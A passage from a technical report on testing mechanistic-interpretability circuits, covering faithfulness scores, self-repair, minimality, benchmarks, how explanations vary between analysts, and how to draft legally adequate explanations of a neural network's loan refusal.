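| N | −2 | −25% | −67% |

The circuit of A and B exceeds 100% because it omits N, which works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Exceeding 100% is a fault in an explanation, because the circuit describes a more confident network than the real one. The last column shows why a percentage should be reported with its formula. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a simple share, and it would differ from the normalised score if the fully ablated model still preferred one of the names.

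The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model leads by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit leads by 3 and 0.3. Averaging the leads first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the second method substantially raised the score of the 26 heads. On a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model had almost no lead there. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences, which weakens the case for using it to explain one decision.

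### How the ablation moves the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every faithfulness score: the size of the units, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Miller and colleagues varied the prompts and some of these choices for the 26 heads.

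| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |

When they ablated connections and took token positions into account, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because they think this version best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

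Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny compiled transformers. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's activation with zero removes the position, so the connection appears essential. An activation from another prompt carries the same position, so substituting it changes nothing and the connection appears unused. ACDC had done badly on this transformer with activations from other prompts because it was scored against the list of correct connections for zeros. With a matching list, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

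So the choice of ablation partly defines the task. An analyst who counts "deciding that a name comes next" as part of the behaviour should replace activations with zeros, and one who cares only about the choice between names should replace them with averages. Since 2025, the MIB benchmark has supplied a fixed counterfactual prompt for every test prompt. This makes scores comparable between methods, although they still depend on which counterfactual prompts were chosen.

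### Completeness and self-repair

If the model can still do the task after the analyst removes the circuit, the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' criterion is stricter. For every subset K of the circuit, the *incompleteness score*

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K. In the bank's three-unit network, a circuit that contains only h1 gives the same approval as the full network. But when the analyst removes h1 from both, the circuit gives a refusal and the full network, which still has h2, gives an approval.

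Wang and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so an examiner who tested only faithfulness would have preferred it. Its flaw showed when they removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, because the model's performance fell far less. The full circuit of 26 heads passed this test and another that removed random subsets of heads. However, a deliberate search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole of the original lead, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of the subsets the search found.

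The backup heads are an example of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network make up for a part that the analyst has removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it during the recall of facts, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across model sizes and families, but the repair was imperfect. *The Hydra Effect* also raised the question of whether responsibility for the output lies with the component that acted or with the ones that would have replaced it. A company that must explain the procedure it "actually applied" would naturally name the component that acted, but a claim that the decision depended on that component would be false.

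Two papers from 2026 go further. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by removing each candidate u twice, once from the intact model and once after a set S of main components has gone:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S in place

They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always tell a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, their method ranks a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model. When they removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage removing them does. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from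 0.47 to 0.24, so about half remained. The method also requires the analyst to know the main components beforehand.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. Instead of deleting a component, they turned its signal down in steps and measured what later units contributed. The contributions followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A unit with a negative γ pushes against the main signal all the time, and deleting the signal only ends the push. Suppose a head adds 4 to a score, a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head adds, and the rest of the network adds 3. The score is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5, and without the head it is 3. The fall is 2 instead of 4, as if the neuron had repaired half the damage, yet the neuron followed the same rule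 throughout.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 units fitted such a line, and 52 of them were counterweights like this neuron. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small were also counterweights. The straight line holds only within the normal range of the signal. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they chose the 81 units for outputs that favour or suppress words for true and false. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Gong and colleagues' proof concerns perfectly dormant backups, and Ahmad and colleagues found that many real backups are already active.

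### Minimality

A circuit can pass both tests simply by including most of the network. To rule out idle parts, Wang and colleagues required that for every part v there be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Without K, a head with a good backup would look useless. All 26 heads passed, but some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original lead, which is a low bar.

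Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a higher standard. They repeatedly added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of that path's connections. They then required the removal of each real connection to have a larger effect than nearly all of these random removals. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the "Mary" circuit with little effect, and about half of those in the circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

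Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) set out four meanings of "minimal" in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a network's score is the sum of seven parts: a = 3, b = 5, c = −5, d = 1, e = 2, g = −3 and z = 0. The score is 3, and a circuit counts as faithful only if it also gives 3.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part can't go | a, z |
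| Locally minimal | No single part can go | a, b, c |
| Subset-minimal | No part or group of parts can go | d, e |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | a |

The circuit of a, b and c is larger than necessary, because b and c cancel each other out and can be removed together without changing the score. An analyst who removes parts one at a time will miss this, because removing any one of the three changes the score.

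### Random circuits and new prompts

A large enough piece of a network may do a task reasonably well whichever parts it contains. Shi and colleagues therefore compare a circuit with random ones. It passes if they can conclude, with 95% confidence, that

P(gap of the circuit < gap of a random circuit) ≥ 0.9

Against 100 random circuits, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96. The "Mary" circuit and the number-comparison circuit did so easily, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Lan and colleagues also recommend running the discovery method on a null case, such as a random model, as a control. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit there, the original finding is worth little. Some saliency maps failed this kind of check in 2018.

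A circuit can beat random circuits without being the right one, as Shi and colleagues' three stricter tests show. The first requires the circuit and the model to each outperform the other on about half the prompts. The second requires the performance of the network that remains after the circuit is removed to be statistically independent of the full model's. The third tests whether the circuit is minimal.

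| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No idle connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary" in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Number comparison in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

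Only circuits that people had written into the network passed every test. The best-studied circuit in a trained language model failed every strict test, though it was far better than chance.

The last test is how a circuit behaves on prompts that weren't used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's connections, each found by attribution patching on one variant of the "Mary" task. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. These circuits barely work on their own prompts, so the comparison probably shows poor discovery more than poor transfer. It makes sense to test a circuit on new prompts only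 after it has passed on the prompts used to find it.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark combines faithfulness and size. Its four tasks are the "Mary" sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers test each model only on tasks it does well, so they test GPT-2 small only on the "Mary" sentences. A hidden test set for that task contains names and objects that aren't in the public data.

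A method submits circuits of different sizes, and the benchmark computes two scores from their normalised faithfulness f:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. Both are calculated over a range of circuit sizes, where size is the proportion of the connections that a circuit contains. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.5 over half the range and another's score 1.5, while both score 1, the same as the model, over the other half. Both methods have a CMD of 0.25, but the first has a CPR of 0.75 and the second 1.25. CMD is the better guide for someone who has to explain a decision, because the explanation should also cover whatever worked against the result.

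EAP-IG had the best average results when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Later that year, three teams entered the circuit track of a competition based on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the highest CPR on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from a combination of four methods. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits mostly exaggerate the model's behaviour rather than explain it. The best CMD on that task was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG, so there is little room left to improve. Results are less settled on harder tasks. The team with the best CMD results overall filtered out connections with unstable effects, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

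In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. In the latest comparison, from *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Matryoshka Attribution has the best CPR, mostly by overshooting 1, but the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, does better on CMD. Nobody seems to have compared JuntaLearner with RelP, so it is unclear which method matches the model best.

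The benchmark also tests labels. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may store "carry the one" somewhere. If it does, replacing that activation with the one from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method at the best layer predicted the outcome of such swaps 65% of the time. When the swapped concept was the answer to an easy science question, accuracy was 99% to 100%. Methods trained with examples of the concept did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

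### Two kinds of guarantee

All these tests use a sample of prompts, so a circuit could fail on the next one. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof. They choose some inputs, a distance ε and a tolerance δ, and prove that

‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of a chosen input

where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the model. This covers infinitely many inputs. It assumes fixed replacement values for the parts outside the circuit, but a second guarantee covers every value that those parts could take on any input in a given region. To get the proof, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output.

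They tested this on small image networks, including ones that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by an ordinary sampling method stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. For digits, finding a proved circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for sampling. Verifiers can't yet handle leading models, but a lender's scoring network might be small enough to verify.

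Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something else, that the circuit would stay the same if the analyst had used slightly different examples. They run any discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. A component is in if it appears in more than a proportion τ of the runs, out if it is missing from more than that, and otherwise left undecided and excluded. With 99.9% confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change if someone added, deleted or replaced up to r examples, where

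r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each example from a run. For images they mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives 1.17, rounded down to 1. So the guarantee covers a change to a single example. The largest radius they report is 59. At the same τ, that takes p = 0.99, so each run sees about one example in a hundred.

| | Hadad and colleagues | Anani and colleagues |
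|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The circuit's output, within δ of the model's | The choice of components |
| What may vary | The input, or the replacement values, within a region | Up to r of the examples used for discovery |
| Certainty | Proof | 99.9% confidence |
| Models | Small image networks | Image models such as ResNet-101; GPT-2 small |

The second guarantee covers only stability, so a discovery method that ignored the examples and always returned the same wrong heads would get a perfect certificate. The practical results are still good. On the "Mary" task, a certified circuit got every answer right with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%.

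The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits recognised 94% and the full model only 7%. Anani and colleagues see this as evidence that the circuits capture the real concept. But each circuit was derived from examples of a single class and tested only on photographs of that class. And, as with the 125% problem, a circuit that is right where the model is wrong can't explain the model's mistake.

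### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case, even for plain MLPs, and that some remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves a related result about inputs that helps explain why: finding the smallest set of inputs sufficient for an MLP's decision is *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*. Problems in this class involve one search inside another. Here the analyst has to search through possible sets and, for each one, check that no combination of values for the other inputs would change the decision.

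Weaker goals take much less computation. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which a binary search can find. The search puts the parts in order and keeps halving the list until it reaches a point where one more part turns an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. Hadad and colleagues compare the number of faithfulness tests that each goal needs. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, their formulas give roughly 15 tests for a quasi-minimal circuit and up to a billion for a locally minimal one. A single pass through all the connections takes 32,491 tests and guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Adding parts can do so in the example with seven parts, where a alone gives 3 and a with b gives 8. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions on their guarantees that rule this out.

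Worst-case hardness means that, unless P = NP, no method is fast on every network. A particular network may still be easy, and the hardness doesn't prevent testing a known circuit on a sample of prompts. To search for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues rely on an NP-complete problem that modern solvers often handle well. They look for small groups of parts whose removal breaks faithfulness. Under the same conditions, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a part from every group. In some runs, a circuit from the simple pass was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists under those conditions.

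For most trained networks nobody has such a proof, so an analyst who calls a circuit "the smallest" is usually guessing. A refused applicant doesn't need the smallest circuit, though, because a few idle parts only make the explanation longer. Leaving out a part is the more serious error, since it can make the explanation wrong.

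## Checking whether two analysts reach the same answer

A lender and an authority could each find a circuit in the same network, put it through these tests, and still name different parts. This may happen because the network has several equally good explanations, or because the analysts used different data or settings. An authority that reads only one of the two reports cannot tell that the other was possible.

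### Many explanations of one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two rules always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation has to identify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

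The researchers first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 always gave the right answer. For each of those 85, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from a rule and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if copying those neurons' activations from another run changed the output exactly as the rule predicts. They tried only two rules and found 159 perfect matches, some for each rule.

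When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first approach never found exactly one explanation for a network. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, so spare capacity is probably one reason there are so many.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. A circuit only had to give the right answers to be counted, and many of the 85 probably differ only by a connection that does nothing. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a strict causal test and include two different rules. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

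Méloux and colleagues still see a role for explanation. One option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, much as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would settle which explanation to accept, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an alternative. The first option is good enough for an engineer but less suitable for a company that must describe the procedure it "actually applied", because two explanations could predict the same decisions but differ on whether the network inferred an applicant's ethnic origin in reaching them.

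### Variation between samples and settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but an analyst can repeat the search and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared the circuits using the *Jaccard index*:

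J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across three tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that overlap share about 72. The circuits differ partly because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean. For the fast estimates from attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

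Changing the settings made a bigger difference. On the number-comparison task in a small Llama model, the researchers tried seven configurations. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the full model equally often, on about 20% of prompts. One of these six was the most typical circuit of the set, and the other five overlapped with it by only 0.09 to 0.57. An examiner looking only at the error rate would have had no reason to prefer one over another. But the circuits had only 10 to 28 connections, so a few borderline connections could change the overlap a lot.

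Méloux and colleagues point out that such instability doesn't prove that a network has several valid explanations, because more data or better estimates might remove some of it. They recommend publishing the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### From circuits to Annex IV statements

Two circuits with few connections in common could still support the same sentence in a technical file. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the "Mary" task. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every analytic choice from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of choices, called specifications, each standing for an analyst with defensible settings. Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit that met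 the study's threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the file that Annex IV requires. In the main version, the statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The *flip rate* is the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

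N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give statement c. Suppose that five of ten analysts write "early", three write "late" and two write "middle". Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 agree. The other 62 disagree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%. The most common statement, "early", has a share of 50%.

In the real data, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies mainly in the late layers. Mahale also wrote statements for the person affected by a decision, starting with the part of the input that mattered. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

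The next table shows what would happen if everyone had to make one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate once everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

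No single standard would solve the problem. The size of the circuit matters more than any of these choices, but analysts set it only indirectly, through the threshold rule. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and kept only the layers, the flip rate was 57.3%. Also limiting the comparison to circuits of equal size lowered the rate to 27.1%. Much of the conflict between "early" and "late" therefore comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones.

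The flip rate is 27.5% when the statement again includes size and size is still held fixed, but this lower figure covers a wide range. A third of the circuits have only ten connections, and their statements flip in 45% of pairs. More than a quarter have 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model's total, and their statements never flip. That consistency is unimpressive, because a circuit that big probably includes part of almost every component and gets the same label whatever the analyst does.

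Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so circuit discovery does find something real. But it outperforms random selection only for circuits of up to 200 connections, because larger random circuits touch so many components that they nearly always get the same label too.

### A rule for what a provider may file

Mahale proposes that a provider may file a claim only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

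where π* is the share of specifications that give the most common statement and α is the disagreement that the authority tolerates. With α at 5%, 10% or 20%, the statement needs a share of 95%, 90% or 80%. Mahale tried six versions of the statement, three for authorities and three for affected people, and the best reached 72.9%. The provider would also have to list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the program that writes the statement, and report how many specifications gave no result.

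This rule spares an authority from having to decide which method is right. But the provider draws up the list of choices and the possible statements, and could pass easily with a claim as vague as "several layers contribute". Analysts who all use the same faulty method will also agree with one another, and only a minority may use the best method. The rule makes more sense for rejecting unstable claims than for accepting stable ones.

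### How much weight the study can bear

The study covers one task on one small, old model, and Mahale is its only author. Mahale had fixed the plan for a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, but had not run it when the paper appeared on 12 August 2026.

The 7,561 surviving specifications also over-represent *comprehensiveness*, a measure of how much damage removing the circuit does. It accounts for 52% of them instead of the intended quarter, because nearly all specifications that used it produced a circuit, while only 22% of those that used *sufficiency*, a measure of how well the circuit works alone, did so. If "no circuit found" counted as an answer, it would be the most common one, at 52% of all specifications tried.

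In some of the flips, both analysts can be right, because one measures whether a part is necessary and the other whether it is sufficient, and a part can be either without being both. An authority that receives only the statement can't tell when this has happened, which is a reason to require the statement to name the measure.

The results also depend heavily on the program that writes the statements. Its exact cut-offs for circuit size matter little, since other ways of dividing circuits by size give flip rates between 70% and 77%. A more serious doubt is whether the statements should report layers. Annex IV doesn't mention them, and an authority would probably rather read that the model "picks the name that occurs only once". Mahale did not test whether statements of that kind are more stable. The two-way statement for affected people is closer to what the law requires, and its flip rate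 of 39.5% is more worrying for a lender.

Mahale, an independent researcher, also develops Glassbox, a toolkit that drafts Annex IV documentation from circuit analyses. It grades explanations from A to D, using thresholds that Mahale set and no regulator has endorsed, and gives GPT-2 small a C on the "Mary" task. Mahale's interest in the toolkit doesn't obviously favour the study's result, which counts against filing the kind of quick, single analysis that Glassbox makes easy. But a rule requiring thousands of runs would create demand for software, and Glassbox 4.2.6 already offers tests with several types of corrupted prompt.

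### Many circuits and one mechanism

The flip rate would matter much less if the different circuits all described one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that this can happen in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a sequence-copying task in which the model continues "A B C D … A B C" with D. They varied only how common the words were, taking three separate samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

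The circuits seemed to specialise in rare or common words, judging by their connections. But even circuits for equally common words differed a great deal from one sample to the next. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of their connections appeared in all three searches.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. A circuit from one sample was 99% to 102% as accurate on another sample as on its own. In the largest model, adding the connections that appeared for only one frequency band to the core that all bands shared raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. When the researchers copied activations from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. As a check, they trained small networks that used two different rules, and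 their tests detected the difference.

They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The whole experiment took about 736 hours of processor time, which would be practical for a bank.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that many analysts test a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components active, not just the connections they selected. For the shared core in the largest model, this shortcut raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. An examiner should therefore ask which connections were active in the test.

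Mahale anticipated the objection and checked whether the circuits succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of them. Some of this agreement is bound to occur by chance, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

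This reply is weaker than it looks. Average accuracy in Mahale's pool ranges from 51% to 95%, depending on the circuit's size. At the lower end, the circuits may barely do the task, and if so, they can't show whether two working circuits share a mechanism. At the upper end, kappa is still below 0.05, but it depends on a few mistakes, which could come from whatever each circuit omits.

The same correction also weakens one of the opposing results. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model. But these circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The paper's case depends on its transfer and copying experiments, which are much more convincing.

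The two studies are compatible. Circuits that work well and were found with the same method may well describe one mechanism, but when the method varies too, many of the circuits don't work well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ACDC with EAP-IG at the same circuit size, the new circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Even if two circuits are interchangeable, lists of their parts will differ, and a reader can't tell from the lists that the difference is harmless.

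### Proposals for auditing such claims

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism inside small networks that learn *group operations*, such as combining two rotations of a shape. A third study later found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform for the replications, failed experiments and criticisms that rarely make it into papers. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that readers would get a warning when one of these proved false. For claims based on activation patching, they outline an audit in ten steps:

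1. Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked.
4. Check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the behaviour.
5. Check that the measure fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the patched units match the claim.
7. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts without patching.
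8. Reproduce some of the results.
9. Repeat the analysis with other measures, corruptions, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for redundant or opposing parts, and record the limits.

The ninth step would expose the instability Mahale measured, but Lan and colleagues don't say how much variation is too much. The overlap of 0.8 and the shares of 80% to 95% could serve as thresholds, though each is only its proposers' suggestion. Lan and colleagues intend the guidelines as minimum requirements, not as proof that a claim is correct, and advise against relying on them before people have tried them in practice. The platform would also need many volunteers, and researchers currently get little credit for checking one another's work.

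They illustrate the audit with an invented study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study's central claim is that certain components are responsible for the flags. The auditors confirm that the corrupted prompts are sound and reproduce the main plots with new random seeds. Then they notice that the study's only metric was the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the components the study identified have no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors therefore reject the central claim, which they would have approved if they had stopped after reproducing the plots.

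## Writing a statement that the evidence supports

The auditors of the invented heart attack study could test and reject its central claim because the claim specified which components did what. A statement about a refused loan should be as easy to check. Its author has to decide who it is for, whether it concerns data, criteria or components, how far it applies and which test supports it.

The choice of reader affects the rest of the statement. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences in European and French law: data scientists, the people who operate a system, the citizens it affects, and regulators, judges or auditors. A refused loan applicant wants to know whether to dispute the decision or what to change. A loan officer needs to know when to distrust the score, and an authority needs to know whether the lender's claims hold for thousands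 of other people.

### A refusal and four drafts

Suppose a lender's network uses two facts, the percentage of income that goes on debt payments (d) and the number of months in the current job (m). It has two hidden units:

a = max(0, d − 30)

b = max(0, 24 − m)

score = 100 − 2a − b

The lender approves applications that score at least 70. One applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments and has been in her job for 12 months. This gives a = 15, b = 12 and a score of 58, so the lender refuses her. Real scoring networks are much larger, but this one is enough to show how each of the following sentences could go wrong.

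| Draft sentence | Most useful to | Duty it could plausibly help to meet |
|---|---|---|
| "A neural network assessed your application using your debts and your time in your job." | Any reader, as background | Data used (GDPR); role of the system (AI Act, Article 86) |
| "Had your debt payments been 39% of your income instead of 45%, we would have approved your application." | The applicant | Logic involved (GDPR); effects on the decision (Consumer Credit Directive) |
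| "Your debt was the main reason." | The applicant, a loan officer | Principal reasons (US Regulation B); main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) |
| "Units a and b made the decision." | The developer, an authority | Possibly part of the technical file (AI Act, Annex IV) |

Article 86 may not apply to a consumer loan. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already grants the right to an explanation.

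**The description of the system.** The lender can support this sentence from its own records, such as the model version, the list of inputs and a log of who handled the application. The sentence would be false if the network also received her postcode, or if a loan officer had overruled the score. But even when true, it applies equally to every applicant, including the successful ones. It gives less information than the "equal weighting" explanation that an Austrian court found insufficient for CK.

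**The debt counterfactual.** To support this one, the lender runs the same version of the model again with one number changed.

| Debt payments (% of income) | Months in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 12 | 58 | Refusal |
| 39 | 12 | 70 | Approval |
| 45 | 24 | 70 | Approval |
| 39 | 0 | 58 | Refusal |

The second row confirms the draft for the network. The sentence would still be false if the lender also had a separate rule, such as refusing anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and she had missed one. The lender therefore has to rerun the whole decision process, not just the network.

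If she treats the sentence as advice, she may find a better-paid job, as in the last row. That would lower her debt payments to 39% of her income but reset her months in the job to zero, and she would score 58 again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) warns that counterfactuals often ignore such links between inputs. Adding "with everything else unchanged" to the draft would make its limits clear.

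The applicant loses 30 points for her debts and 12 for her short time in the job, so debt looks like the main reason when she is compared with someone who loses no points. An applicant who just passed, with debt payments of 43% and 20 months in the job, loses 26 points for debt and 4 for the job. Compared with that person, she is 4 points worse on debt and 8 points worse on employment, so her time in the job is the main reason. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same figures here because the score is a simple sum, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

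A lender that wants to name a main reason should state the comparison it used and check that the ranking stays the same under other reasonable comparisons. Here the ranking changes, so the lender should drop the sentence that names a main reason. "Your debt payments and your short time in your job both lowered your score" is weaker but is true under both comparisons. Regulation B permits several reasons, so an American creditor can list both.

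**The components.** Each unit seems decisive when the lender sets it to zero, because zeroing a raises the score to 88, zeroing b raises it to 70, and either change reverses the refusal. If the lender instead copies in activations from the applicant who just passed, replacing a gives 62 and replacing b gives 66, and the refusal is reversed only when both are replaced, which gives 70. The sentence also omits the pass mark, which the lender chose and which made a score of 58 a refusal.

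In a larger network, the sentence would also have to pass the tests for faithfulness, backups and stability, including one like Mahale's proposed filing rule. An authority investigating discrimination might ask for that evidence.

The lender could then send this letter:

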